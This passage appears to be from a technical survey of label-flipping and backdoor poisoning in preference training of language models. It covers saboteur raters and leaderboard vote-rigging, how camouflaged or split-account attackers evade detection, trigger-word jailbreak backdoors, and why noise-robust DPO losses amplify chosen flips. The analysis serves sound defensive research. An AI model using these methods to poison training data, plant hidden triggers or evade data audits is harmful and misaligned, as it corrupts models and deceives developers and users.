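A user who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time might be fully attentive when the models are close (μⱼ = 0.6, ηⱼ = 1), or barely attentive when one is always better (μⱼ = 1, ηⱼ = 0.2). Both explanations give the same distribution of labels, so even a very long history can't distinguish them. Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few dozen comparisons to estimate μⱼ. That may be too few when the models are close, because 50 labels give a standard error of about 7 percentage points if the true rate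 is 60%.

Their scale cannot represent someone who deliberately chooses the worse response. The closest fit for such a user is an attentiveness of zero, so the method would probably discard them as careless. That would protect the trained model, but the developer would mistake deliberate bad choices for carelessness.

### A saboteur who is honest most of the time

A reliability model with one number per rater can also miss someone who is honest except on one subject. Suppose a rater gives 1,000 labels and would normally agree with the consensus 75% of the time, but inverts all 30 labels on comparisons about a bank.

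Agreement on the 30 comparisons about the bank falls from 75% to 25%. Across all 1,000 comparisons, the expected number of agreements is 0.75 × 970 + 0.25 × 30 = 735, so overall agreement falls from 75% to 73.5%. The overall rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so this drop is only 1.1 standard deviations. An ordinary rater would fall that far below average about one time in seven. On the bank comparisons, the standard deviation is 7.9 points, so the 50-point drop is 6.3 standard deviations.

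The developer doesn't need to suspect the bank in advance. Checking 227 raters (the size of MultiPref's pool) on 100 subjects each would take 22,700 tests. With a threshold strict enough to keep the chance of any false alarm across them below 5%, the developer would still catch this rater about nine times in ten.

The advantage disappears if the saboteur splits the work among several accounts. If three accounts each invert ten labels about the bank, the same threshold flags each one only about 6% of the time. Real datasets may also have too few labels per rater. MultiPref averages about 184 labels per rater, so a subject that makes up 3% of the data would have only five or six labels from each person.

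Gupta and Narayanan also let a rater's flip probability vary with the pair of items in one version of their model. This version could treat a rater as reliable on cooking but usually flipping labels on banks, though it must estimate more quantities from the same labels. If saboteurs supply most of the labels about the bank, they set the consensus there, and the honest raters will look unusual.

Even a correct detection doesn't establish motive. The rater may have had a bad experience with the bank, or may know something about it that others don't. But the developer now has a name and 30 specific labels to ask about.

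### Testing voters on chatbot leaderboards

Public leaderboards are a good place to test these ideas because voters have an incentive to cheat. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a user writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into a ranking.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that an attacker can identify with over 95% accuracy which model wrote an answer, and can then vote for a chosen model whenever it appears. In their simulation, moving the fifth-ranked model to first place took 3,127 votes. Casting them took about 206,000 interactions because the chosen model appeared in only a small share of the matches.

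They also worked with the site's developers to design a test for malicious voters. It uses past votes to estimate how ordinary users vote, then calculates how probable a user's whole voting record would be under that pattern. The test flags the user if fewer than 1% of simulated ordinary users have a record that improbable, so it also flags about 1% of honest users.

The test caught attackers who always voted for their chosen model and voted at random in other matches. It missed attackers who used the public ranking to vote like everyone else when their model was absent. Huang and colleagues proposed publishing a slightly altered ranking, so that anyone who copied it would make recognizable mistakes. Larger alterations caught more attackers but made the published ranking less accurate.

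*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same defence against more strategies. The defence detected attackers who voted at random when their model was absent, but was less able to detect those who used every match to help their model, including matches between two of its rivals. Filtering out votes that conflicted with the models' usual win rates reduced the benefit, but these attacks could still raise a model by more than six places.

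In *Leaderboard Hacking* (November 2026), Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues proposed looking for voters whose votes always improve one model's position, since honest votes on unrelated models should have mixed effects. In one attack they studied, the attacker votes for a chosen model when it appears and for the worse model otherwise. Adding up to 10,000 such votes to a dataset of about 100,000 raised models by as many as 15 places. Someone who follows this rule inverts nearly every match between rivals, so a reliability model such as Crowd-BT should detect them. But Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that manipulation is still hard to detect if a group of users shares the work, or if each user manipulates only some of their votes, as the camouflaged rater does.

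In another of their attacks, the attacker writes prompts that suit the chosen model and then votes sincerely. With prompts in Hungarian, one model rose from 33rd place to 18th. Because none of the labels is flipped, a test for dishonest voting would not detect this attack. As a remedy, Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, which limits how much any one group can affect the ranking.

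### Limiting the damage when voters collude

Another approach accepts that some saboteurs will go undetected and tries to limit their influence. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) studies voters who compare pairs of items. Honest voters follow the Bradley–Terry model. The others, called Byzantine voters after a term for arbitrary failures in computer networks, can vote however they like. They know the true scores, the honest votes and the ranking algorithm, and they can coordinate.

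Datar and colleagues show that Rank Centrality, a standard ranking method, can fail under a simple attack. If a constant fraction of voters always choose the worse item, the error in its estimated scores doesn't shrink towards zero as the number of items grows.

Their own method has a group of voters compare one item with each of its assigned opponents. For every way of dividing the opponents into two sets, it calculates how strongly each voter favours the item against one set relative to the other, and compares the result with the median across voters. If too many voters are far from the median for some division, the method removes those voters. It repeats this for every item, then runs Rank Centrality on the remaining votes.

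The median is a safe reference point because most voters are honest. Saboteurs who push together in any direction stand out in at least one division. The saboteurs who remain have voted so much like honest people that they can't change the scores much, so Datar and colleagues see no need to remove them.

The guarantee applies when the Byzantine share is at most (1 − ε)/2 for some ε above zero, which means strictly less than half. It also needs k voters for each pair, where k is at least 18/ε² times the largest number of opponents any item has, written d_max. With high probability, the relative error in the scores is then at most

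480 b^(5/2) × max(d_max/k, √(log k / d_min)),

where b is the highest true score divided by the lowest and d_min is the smallest number of opponents. These scores are exponentials of the rewards, so a reward range of 3 means that b is about 20.

Because its constant is so large, the bound describes what happens as the data grow but gives no practical guarantee. Even if all the items were equally good, the bound would fall below 100% only when each item had millions of opponents. The method is also a poor fit for ordinary preference data, where most responses have only one opponent.

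Datar and colleagues assume that every voter, honest or not, always repeats their first answer, so asking the same question again doesn't help in their model. They also prove that no algorithm can work for every set of true scores when at least half the voters are Byzantine. The Byzantine voters can then collude to vote as honest people would if the scores were different, so the votes alone aren't enough to tell which group is honest.

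### Trusted labels when most raters are unreliable

A few trusted labels can break that tie. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) consider n raters who score n items between 0 and 1. A fraction α of the raters are reliable. The rest can behave arbitrarily, collude and know how the reliable raters behave. The person running the project wants to find the best fraction β of the items and can score a few personally.

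Their theorem requires each rater to score on the order of

1/(βα³ε⁴)

randomly assigned items, and the project's manager to score on the order of

log(1/(αβε))/(βε²).

With 99% probability, the method then selects a set of items whose average quality is within ε of the best possible for a set of its size. Neither number depends on n, so the manager does no more checking for a million items than for a hundred thousand. And α can be less than one half, so most raters may be adversaries.

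This small amount of checking is enough because reliable raters roughly agree with one another and so form a large cluster. If a fraction α of raters are reliable, there can be at most 1/α separate clusters of that size. With 30% reliable, for example, there are at most three, and the manager only has to find out which one matches the trusted scores. Without those scores, adversaries could copy the reliable raters' behaviour with the items shuffled, and no one could tell from the ratings which group was reliable.

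The theorem's two main assumptions are that reliable raters make independent errors and that they rank items roughly as the manager would, though they may be harsher or more lenient. Independence rules out a shared bias that isn't part of their judgement of quality. In the more general version, if the manager thinks one item is better than another by some amount, each reliable rater's expected scores must differ in the same direction by at least 1/L of that amount, apart from a small allowance. The possible loss in quality then grows in proportion to L + 1. A sincere rater with very different tastes counts as unreliable under this definition.

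Even a fixed amount of work can be large. Suppose that 30% of raters are reliable, the manager wants the better half of the items, and a loss of 0.2 is acceptable. If the theorem's unspecified constants were 1, the manager would score about 175 items, but each rater would have to score about 46,000. Halving the acceptable loss would multiply the raters' work by 16. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the raters' work can probably be reduced, but that the manager's is close to the minimum.

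The theorem also covers ratings, not comparisons, and it limits only the average loss. If an adversary causes 250 of 50,000 selected responses to be worthless instead of perfect, the average falls by 0.005. That is far less than the 0.2 the theorem permits, even if all 250 responses recommend the same bank.

### Gold questions

A cheaper way to use trusted labels is to hide questions that have them among the ordinary ones. Annotation companies call these gold questions. In image labelling, they can use pictures whose correct label is known, but many preference comparisons have no known answer.

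Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a gold question for preference raters should have a nearly certain answer and look like any other question. As candidates, they use the comparisons on which a reward model is most confident, and they suggest that experts then review them. In most of the six datasets they examined, the model agreed with the human label more than 90% of the time on the tenth of comparisons where it was most confident.

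They tested the idea with 90 people on Prolific. Some gold questions were ordinary comparisons chosen in this way, while others contained an explicit instruction such as "Please select the first option". For each type, they compared how accurate people were on the rest of the task, depending on whether they had answered every gold question correctly or missed at least one. The gap was larger for the ordinary-looking questions, so these were better at identifying careful raters. Following an explicit instruction mainly shows that someone noticed it.

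Raters may also adapt to being tested. In Liu, Cai and colleagues' theory, a rater who knows that a bonus depends on passing reduces their effort until they only just pass. The variance in the test's result would fall exponentially with the number of gold questions, n, if effort were fixed, but it falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n) when raters adapt. Going from 100 questions to 10,000 then reduces the variance by a factor of about 14.

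That theory is about people who want to save effort. A saboteur who wants to change a model's answers about one bank can label everything else carefully. Suppose 50 of a rater's 1,000 questions are gold, and a normal rater misses 10% of them. The camouflaged saboteur's 30 targeted labels would include one or two gold questions on average. Inverting those would raise the expected number of misses from 5 to about 6, well within ordinary variation. To catch this rater, the developer would need many gold questions about the bank.

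Because gold questions are chosen for their obvious answers, an adversary who flips only close calls, as RankPoison does, would answer them all correctly. If a reward model trained on corrupted labels proposes the gold answers, it may be most confident that the response recommending the bank is better, and honest raters would then fail the test. The developer needs an independent person to check the gold answers, especially on subjects someone might have reason to target.

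## Why chosen flips do more damage than random ones

An adversary who flips only close calls, where the two responses are about equally good, can pass every gold question. The algebra of DPO suggests that these flips can still matter, because how far a flip moves the model depends on how much the two responses differ, and equally good responses can differ a great deal.

### How one flip moves the model

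*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) works out the effect of a flip for a simplified language model, called a log-linear model. The model describes each response by a fixed list of numbers, called features, which might measure its length or politeness. The log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of its features, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Training changes the weights, written θ, but not the features.

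For one comparison, let v be the winner's features minus the loser's. The constant for the prompt cancels, and the logit in the DPO loss becomes

z = β (θ − θ_ref) · v,

where θ_ref holds the weights of the reference model, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

Training lowers the loss, −log σ(z), by moving the weights in the opposite direction to its gradient. With the label intact, the gradient is −β(1 − σ(z))v. A flip swaps winner and loser, which changes the sign of both v and z, so the gradient becomes βσ(z)v. The difference between the two is

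βσ(z)v + β(1 − σ(z))v = βv.

The shift caused by flipping a label does not depend on the weights θ. As the model learns the honest preference, an intact label pushes on it less and a flipped label pushes back harder, but the difference between them stays the same. An adversary who knows the features can therefore calculate the shift from any flip before training begins. The shifts from several flips add up, so the adversary is choosing which vectors v to include in a sum.

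Yang and colleagues later used the length of βv to score how much harm a flip could do. Reversing v doesn't change its length, so a developer can compute the same score from labels that may already be corrupted.

Random flips involve no such choice. At the start of training the model equals its reference, so z is 0 for every comparison. An intact label contributes −(β/2)v to the gradient, and a flipped one contributes (β/2)v. With random flips at rate ε, the average contribution is

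−(1 − 2ε)(β/2)v.

At ε = 10%, the average gradient is 20% smaller but points in the same direction. Later in training, the average contribution is −β(1 − ε − σ(z))v, which reaches zero when σ(z) = 1 − ε. The flips therefore limit the model's confidence, just as they limit a reward model's margins. Some comparisons reach this limit before others, so random flips can also eventually change the overall direction of training, but no one chooses the new direction.

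### Ten flips out of a hundred

Suppose a dataset has 100 comparisons. In 90 of them, the responses differ only in accuracy, and the label favours the more accurate one. In the other 10, the responses differ only in whether they recommend a certain bank, and the label favours the one that doesn't. If every difference has size 1 and β = 1, each label contributes a gradient of size 0.5 at the start of training.

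| Labels | Pull towards accuracy | Pull away from the bank |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 45 | 5 |
| Ten random flips, on average | 36 | 4 |
| All ten bank labels flipped | 45 | −5 |

Flipping ten of the 100 labels at random changes nine accuracy labels and one bank label on average, which weakens both lessons by 20%. An adversary who flips all ten bank labels causes the same 10% error rate, but reverses the bank lesson and leaves the accuracy lesson at full strength.

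An adversary could tip the model towards the bank with six chosen flips. Ten random flips would hit six or more of the bank labels in only about one dataset in 31,000. The adversary would need 46 flips to reverse the lesson about accuracy, so the easiest lessons to reverse are those the model learns from few comparisons.

The sabotaged dataset can also look cleaner to a developer who judges labels by how well the model fits them. After long training on the typical set of random flips, the model favours the honest winner in every comparison, so it contradicts the ten flipped labels. After long training on the chosen flips, it contradicts none of its training labels.

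### Damage and visibility

Suppose honest raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, and their reward is a weighted sum of the same features with weights w. The margin of a comparison is w · v, where v is the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. The damage a flip can do depends on the length of v, but how surprising the flipped label looks depends on the margin. A long v can have a margin of zero, so a flip can be damaging even when the flipped label looks no more surprising than the original.

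Suppose a reward equals accuracy minus wordiness. One response is 2 units more accurate than another but also 2 units wordier, so the margin is 0 and the feature difference v has a length of about 2.8. Honest raters split evenly, and the label's loss under the honest reward is 0.69 whether or not someone flipped it. In a second comparison, the responses differ only by 1 unit of accuracy. Flipping that label raises its loss from 0.31 to 1.31 but shifts the gradient only about a third as much as flipping the first label.

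Under the honest model, flipping a label with margin m reduces its log-probability by exactly m. Over a whole attack, the total reduction is w · Σv and the gradient shift is βΣv. So, as a group, the flipped labels look implausible only to the extent that they push the model against the honest reward. An adversary who wants less accurate answers can't avoid this, but one who wants the model to recommend a bank can keep the total reduction at zero if honest raters don't care about banks.

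This link between damage and visibility is inferred from the formulas; Yang and colleagues do not prove it. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used the same idea to design attacks for *PoisonBench*, which tests how easily corrupted preference data can mislead language models. They flipped labels to lower one quality at a time, and favoured pairs of similar overall quality because such flips are "more covert". In the pairs they used to attack truthfulness, the two responses averaged 13.3 and 13.1 overall, but 4.9 and 2.6 for truthfulness. Real datasets thus contain many pairs that are nearly tied overall but still very different in a way that matters.

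One weakness in the argument is that near-ties hide a flip only from someone who examines labels one at a time. If honest raters don't care about the bank, it should win about half of the otherwise even comparisons. An adversary who flips every loss raises the bank's win rate in these comparisons to 100%, which would be obvious to anyone who tabulated wins by bank.

Avoiding obvious flips can also make an attack much weaker. RankPoison lengthened answers less than half as much when it flipped only close pairs, probably because few pairs were both nearly tied and very different in length.

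A large difference on a human rating scale doesn't guarantee a large effect on the model either. Fu and colleagues flipped equal numbers of comparisons to attack helpfulness and honesty, and the average gap in the targeted score was about 2 points in both attacks. Across 21 models, helpfulness fell by 21% to 58%, but honesty fell by only 0.2% to 12%. The formula uses differences between the model's own features, which may not match what annotators scored.

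Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tested whether an attack works better when it targets pairs with large margins. They added a secret trigger word to some prompts in HH-RLHF and labelled the more harmful response as the better one. They chose these conversations either at random or by how far apart a clean reward model scored the two responses on harmfulness. The table shows how often the corrupted reward models still scored the safer response higher when the trigger was present.

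| Share of data corrupted | Pairs picked at random | Pairs with the largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 49.1% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.0% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.1% |

Lower figures mean a more successful attack, so picking the largest differences helped the attack at one rate and hurt it at another. The choice of conversations probably mattered little because every corrupted one taught the same association between the trigger and harmful answers. The result also suggests that an adversary loses little by leaving the most obvious pairs alone, though the experiment did not test near-ties separately.

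In the log-linear model, a flip shifts the gradient by a constant amount. Yang and colleagues show that in an ordinary neural network, a flip still shifts the gradient by β times a difference between the two responses, but that difference changes as the network learns. An adversary can therefore calculate the shift only for a given setting of the weights. The shift is also constant for a separate reward model with fixed features, but the attack must then still work after a second stage of training.

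### How few flips are enough

An adversary who wants the model to end up with particular weights has to make those weights the point where training stops. The gradient must be zero there, so the shifts from the flips have to cancel the gradient of the clean data at that point, written g. Yang and colleagues assume that each response's feature vector has length at most 1, so v has length at most 2 and no flip can shift the gradient by more than 2β. The adversary therefore needs at least

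‖g‖ / (2β)

flips, where ‖g‖ is the length of g. For the weights that result from flipping all ten bank labels in the earlier example, ‖g‖ is 10β and the bound is five. Five flips would indeed be enough if each of those comparisons differed by 2 units instead of 1. With differences of 1 unit, it takes ten.

Flips work best when they push in the same direction. If all the shifts have length B and lie at right angles to one another, 100 flips move the gradient only ten times as far as one flip. If they are parallel, 100 flips move it 100 times as far. In general, K flips can't move the gradient further than

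B √(K + μK(K − 1)),

where B is now the length of the largest shift, and μ measures the overlap between the two most similar shifts in the dataset, from 0 for right angles to 1 for parallel. In a random sample of 401 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, μ was 0.81, so ten flips could move the gradient at most 9.1 times as far as the strongest single flip. In a sample of the same size chosen for low overlap, μ was 0.26 and the limit was 5.8 times.

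Finding the smallest successful set of flips is computationally hard in general, but it may be easy in a particular dataset. In one test on 50 comparisons, Yang and colleagues picked seven flips at random, calculated their combined shift, and had two search methods look for flips that would reproduce it. Both found the original seven, the faster one in about a seventh of a millisecond. The test shows that an adversary can quickly find a small set when one exists, but not that seven flips could achieve a goal chosen in advance. Seven flips are also already 14% of the labels.

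Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, asked how many fewer flips an existing attack could use to get the same result. They assume a reward model with fixed features, where the labels affect the result only through a single sum of feature differences. Any two sets of flips that change this sum in the same way produce the same reward model, so an adversary can replace one set with a smaller one. The sum has one entry for each feature, so when there are many more comparisons than features, many sets of flips give the same total.

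They also derive a minimum cost. Let d be the part of the planned changes in label probabilities that the features can express, and let c be any other set of changes with the same effect. Then d · c equals d · d. Since d · c can't exceed the largest entry of d times the total size of the changes in c, the cost is at least

(sum of the squares of d) / (largest absolute entry of d).

If d is 0.1 on each of 1,000 comparisons, the attack requires at least 10/0.1 = 100 flips. This calculation is idealised because it assumes that the adversary can change each label's probability by any fraction and that training finds the exact optimum.

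Kusaka and colleagues applied the method to RankPoison attacks that had flipped 5% of the labels. It reduced the number of flips by 8% to 13% on PKU-SafeRLHF and by 20% to 30% on HH-RLHF, which has over twice as many comparisons. It did not reduce the number on a dataset with only 3,820 comparisons, which is smaller than the number of features in most of the models.

On HH-RLHF, however, the attacks that used fewer flips were also weaker. For one model, the increase in answer length fell from 55% to 27%, a proportionally larger drop than the 30% reduction in flips. For another it fell from 108% to 87% with about 30% fewer flips, and for a third from 163% to 127% with 20% fewer. So at most one of the three models gives clear evidence of more damage per flip. In theory, the attacks should lose no effect, but the theory assumes fixed features, whereas these experiments trained the whole model.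 Kusaka and colleagues also derive a far lower number of required flips for the worst case, in which training can change the features freely, but they consider that result too pessimistic to describe practice.

### Whether larger datasets are safer

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, studied an adversary who adds new comparisons instead of flipping old ones. This adversary knows everything about the training process and can write a pair of responses with any desired difference in features. According to Yang and colleagues' summary of the result, the number of comparisons the adversary has to add still grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

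The gradient formula suggests why. If a dataset doubles in size and keeps the same mix of comparisons, the clean gradient at the adversary's target also doubles, but each corrupted comparison still has a limited effect. This applies to both flips and additions. A flip has a larger effect than an addition because it removes an honest label as well as adding a false one. At the start of training, an added comparison shifts the gradient half as much as a flip, and its effect shrinks further once the model predicts its label.

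But the mix doesn't always stay the same. If 900 accuracy comparisons were added to the 100-comparison example, the adversary would still need only six flips to tip the model towards the bank, now 0.6% of the data. Adding 90 honest comparisons about the bank instead would raise the number of flips needed to 51. Honest data protects a model mainly on the subject it covers, at least when the features for different subjects don't overlap, so a developer who doubles a dataset by collecting more questions about cooking gains very little protection against an adversary promoting a bank.

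### How easily attacks succeed in language models

Experiments with language models give different thresholds, largely because they use different training methods. When Rando and Tramèr corrupted only 212 conversations, or 0.5% of the data, the reward model usually scored the more harmful response higher if the trigger was present. Its accuracy without the trigger stayed at about 74%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

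The chatbot was much harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr trained it against the corrupted reward model with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm. They had to corrupt at least 5% of the data before the trigger reliably produced harmful answers. Corrupting 3% was enough if PPO ran for twice as long, or if the attack covered only one subject, murder, but the narrower attack spread poorly to other subjects. They thought 5% might be impractical for a real attacker, and suggested that reinforcement learning tolerates deliberate errors because it already has to tolerate frequent disagreement between annotators.

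Another explanation is that PPO can reward only what the model writes. A corrupted reward model may score harmful answers highly, but PPO will rarely reward them if the model almost never writes them. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* supports this explanation. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) also corrupted supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Under PPO, corrupting either stage alone had almost no effect, even with 5% of the preference labels flipped. Corrupting both made the larger models answer harmful requests when the trigger was present, but the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, resisted.

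The same experiments show why testing each stage separately can mislead. After corrupted fine-tuning, clean preference training reduced the attack's success to nearly zero, so the model appeared to have recovered, but flipped preference labels could still revive the harmful behaviour. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training had suppressed the behaviour without removing it.

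DPO was easier to corrupt. Flipping 2% of the preference labels was enough to make the smallest model comply with every triggered request in the test, and flipping 1.5% made it comply with 92.8% of them. Corrupting 0.5% of the refusal examples in fine-tuning and 1% of the preference labels also achieved complete success. Sanderson and colleagues present this as a fair comparison with corrupting 1.5% of the preference labels alone, but the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes. 0.5% of the 4,500 refusal examples is about 22, whereas 0.5% of the preference data would be roughly 200 if it was the same size as Rando and Tramèr's. The combined attack therefore needed even fewer corrupted examples than the percentages suggest.

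These results seem to conflict with the theory of Nika and colleagues, which suggests that DPO keeps the model closer to its reference than reinforcement learning does when the adversary's target is far away. They assume that reinforcement learning finds the best policy for the corrupted reward. In practice, PPO may never sample the harmful answers that such a policy would give, which could be why it resisted attacks.

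Fu and colleagues measured how the effect of an attack grows with the share of corrupted data. They rewrote preferred answers in HH-RLHF to mention a company or politician and added a trigger phrase to the prompts. Across shares from 0.01% to 5%, the logarithm of how often the model mentioned the name rose roughly in a straight line. They conclude that even a minimal amount of corrupted data can have a substantial effect, but their own equations give little support for this. For Llama-3-8b and the carmaker Tesla, the equation is

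log f = 143.37r − 7.41,

where f is the share of triggered answers that mention the name and r is the share of corrupted data. With no corruption, f is 0.06%. It rises to only 0.07% at r = 0.1% and 0.25% at r = 1%, then to 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. On this curve a small attack achieves almost nothing, and each further percentage point multiplies the effect by about four. The equation can't hold everywhere, since the one for Donald Trump and the same model predicts mentions in 189% of answers at r = 3%.

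Most of these adversaries could do more than flip labels. Rando and Tramèr's attacker wrote the prompts, Fu and colleagues' attacker inserted names into the answers, and Sanderson and colleagues' attacker added triggers. A trigger gives the model a clear signal that honest data never contradicts, much like flipped labels on a subject with no honest comparisons. An adversary who can only flip existing labels has to overcome any honest labels left on the same subject, so the low thresholds for trigger attacks may overstate what flips alone can do.

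The damage also depends on the model. With 3% of the data corrupted, Fu and colleagues' attack raised the frequency of the chosen names by an average of 0.7 percentage points in one model and 82 in another. Model size did not explain the difference, since larger models were more vulnerable in the Qwen-2.5 family but less vulnerable in the Yi-1.5 family. A developer therefore can't assume an attack that failed on one model will fail on another.

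## Label smoothing and noise-corrected losses against chosen flips

A developer who expects mislabelled comparisons can change the DPO loss to allow for them, commonly with label smoothing (cDPO) or the noise-corrected loss (rDPO). Both use a single expected flip rate, ε, and treat flips as random, but they change DPO in opposite directions. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes both as options in its training library, where one setting between 0 and 0.5 supplies ε for either loss.

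### The two losses

Write ℓ(z) = −log σ(z) for the ordinary DPO loss, where z is the language model's implied margin in favour of the labelled winner. If the label is a flip, the loss should have been ℓ(−z) instead. Label smoothing, which Eric Mitchell proposed in a 2023 note, averages the two possibilities:

cDPO loss = (1 − ε) ℓ(z) + ε ℓ(−z).

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second term instead of adding it, and rescale the result:

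rDPO loss = [(1 − ε) ℓ(z) − ε ℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε).

Since ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z, the cDPO loss equals ℓ(z) + εz and the rDPO loss equals ℓ(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε). Smoothing therefore penalizes strong agreement with a label, while the correction rewards it.

The bonus makes sense if flips are random. Suppose a model favours the better response with z = 3, and ε is 0.2.

| Loss | On a correct label | On a flipped label | Average with 20% random flips |
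|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.65 |
| cDPO | 0.65 | 2.45 | 1.01 |
| rDPO | −0.95 | 4.05 | 0.05 |

The rDPO average is 0.05, the same as DPO would give on clean labels. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the two averages match for any model and any ε below one half. The rDPO loss is too high on flipped labels and too low on correct ones, and these errors cancel when a share ε of the labels is flipped. They cancel on every kind of comparison only if each kind has the same share of flips.

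### What the correction achieves on random flips

Chowdhury and colleagues also prove how close rDPO gets to the ideal weights. For a log-linear model with d features and n comparisons, the error shrinks in proportion to

√(d/n) / (1 − 2ε).

Matching the accuracy of DPO on clean data takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, where ε is the flip rate, or 6.25 times at ε = 0.3. The proof assumes that flips are random, that the developer knows ε, that the model's weights stay within a fixed limit, and that the responses vary enough to reveal the effect of every feature. For neural networks, the bound has an extra term that more data doesn't remove.

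In their main experiment, they trained a small language model to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using 10,000 comparisons in which each label was flipped with probability 40%. They then scored its reviews with a sentiment classifier. After 1,000 training steps, the average scores were 0.99 for DPO on clean labels, 0.88 for DPO on the flipped labels, 0.83 for cDPO and 0.99 for rDPO. So the noise correction in rDPO matched training on clean labels, while the label smoothing in cDPO did slightly worse than DPO with no adjustment for the flips.

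Smoothing did help when Chowdhury and colleagues trained a separate reward model and then used PPO. The average was 0.78 with no allowance for noise, 0.87 with smoothing, and 0.94 with the correction. They also cite earlier work in which the same smoothing improved reward models trained on noisy labels. Smoothing may help because a reward model with smaller margins gives PPO less to exploit.

The results were closer on HH-RLHF, with ε set to 0.1. Training raised Llama-2-7b's win rate against the dataset's preferred answers by 45.8% with DPO, 39.2% with cDPO and 51.2% with rDPO.

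Random flips may do little harm even without a correction. Im and Li studied a family of losses that includes DPO and assumed that a model's internal representations form two clusters, one for each preference. They proved that if the clusters are well separated and there are enough comparisons, the trained model almost always picks the better response in new comparisons until the flip rate is close to one half. At one half, its choices are no better than chance. In such data, random flips mostly reduce the model's confidence, and rDPO restores it.

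### One flip under each loss

Under DPO, flipping a label shifts the gradient by βv, where v is the difference between the two responses' features. The same calculation works for the other losses. For each label, the gradient is −βwv, and w measures how hard the label pushes the model:

- DPO: w = σ(−z)
- cDPO: w = σ(−z) − ε
- rDPO: w = σ(−z) + ε/(1 − 2ε)

Chowdhury and colleagues give the gradient weight for each loss. Under DPO, the weight shrinks toward zero as the model assigns the label a higher probability. Under cDPO, it reaches zero when that probability is 1 − ε and becomes negative above that. Under rDPO, it never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.75 at ε = 0.3, so training keeps pushing the model toward a label even after the model has fully learned it.

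The effect of a flip follows from the weights, though this step is a derivation and not a result from their paper. A flip reverses the signs of both v and z, so it shifts the gradient by β[w(z) + w(−z)]v. Since σ(z) and σ(−z) add up to 1, the shifts are

- DPO: βv
- cDPO: (1 − 2ε)βv
- rDPO: βv/(1 − 2ε).

At ε = 0.3, flipping a label shifts the gradient 0.4 times as far under cDPO as under DPO, and 2.5 times as far under rDPO. In a log-linear model, all three shifts stay constant during training. An adversary who can calculate the effect of flips on DPO in advance can therefore do the same for the other two losses.

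Chowdhury and colleagues noticed that rDPO makes larger updates "in the wrong direction" when a label is flipped. They point out that most labels are intact, so on average the updates still go the right way, and faster than under DPO. This average covers the whole dataset, but an adversary may care about only a small part of it.

cDPO reduces the effect of each flip, but this doesn't protect the model because it also reduces the effect of the intact labels. At the start of training, z is 0 for every comparison, so cDPO multiplies the whole DPO gradient by 1 − 2ε, and rDPO divides it by the same number. Either change is equivalent to using a different learning rate, because the gradient points in the same direction under all three losses, whichever labels the adversary has flipped.

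In the earlier dataset, 90 labels pull the model towards accuracy, with a total strength of 45, and ten pull it away from the bank, with a total strength of 5. The table shows the results after ten flips, with ε set to the true rate of 0.1.

| Loss | Accuracy, ten random flips | Bank, ten random flips | Accuracy, all bank labels flipped | Bank, all bank labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36 | 4 | 45 | −5 |
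| cDPO | 29 | 3 | 36 | −4 |
| rDPO | 45 | 5 | 56 | −6 |

rDPO restores both lessons to full strength on average when flips are random, but when an adversary chooses the flips, it strengthens the adversary's lesson along with the honest one. This happens because the developer's flip rate is right for the dataset as a whole but wrong for each kind of comparison. The actual rate is 0% for comparisons about accuracy and 100% for comparisons about the bank.

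### What the model ends up believing

The starting gradient shows which direction the model first moves. How far it moves depends on where the opposing gradients balance, which can also be derived from the losses.

Suppose a dataset contains many comparisons of one kind, and the model treats them all alike. Without tampering, every label would favour the better response, but an adversary has flipped a share f of them. The model's fitted preference is the probability σ(z) that it assigns to the better response after training converges.

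As with random flips, DPO settles where the fitted preference equals 1 − f, the share of labels that favour the better response. Under cDPO, an intact label counts as a vote of size 1 − ε for the better response and a flipped label as a vote of size ε. Adding the votes gives (1 − f)(1 − ε) + fε. Under rDPO, an intact label counts as (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and a flipped label as −ε/(1 − 2ε). The fitted preferences are therefore

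- DPO: 1 − f
- cDPO: (1 − ε) − f(1 − 2ε)
- rDPO: (1 − ε − f)/(1 − 2ε).

The table gives the results for ε = 0.2.

| Share flipped (f) | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| 20% | 80% | 68% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 40% | 44% | 33% |
| 100% | 0% | 20% | 0% |

When f = 0.2, the true rate matches ε and rDPO recovers the honest preference exactly. The flips lower the model's confidence under DPO, and cDPO lowers it again. This may explain why smoothing did worse than DPO in the film-review experiment. At a flip rate of 40%, with ε also set to 0.4, the formulas give 60% for DPO, 52% for cDPO and 100% for rDPO, the same order as the measured scores.

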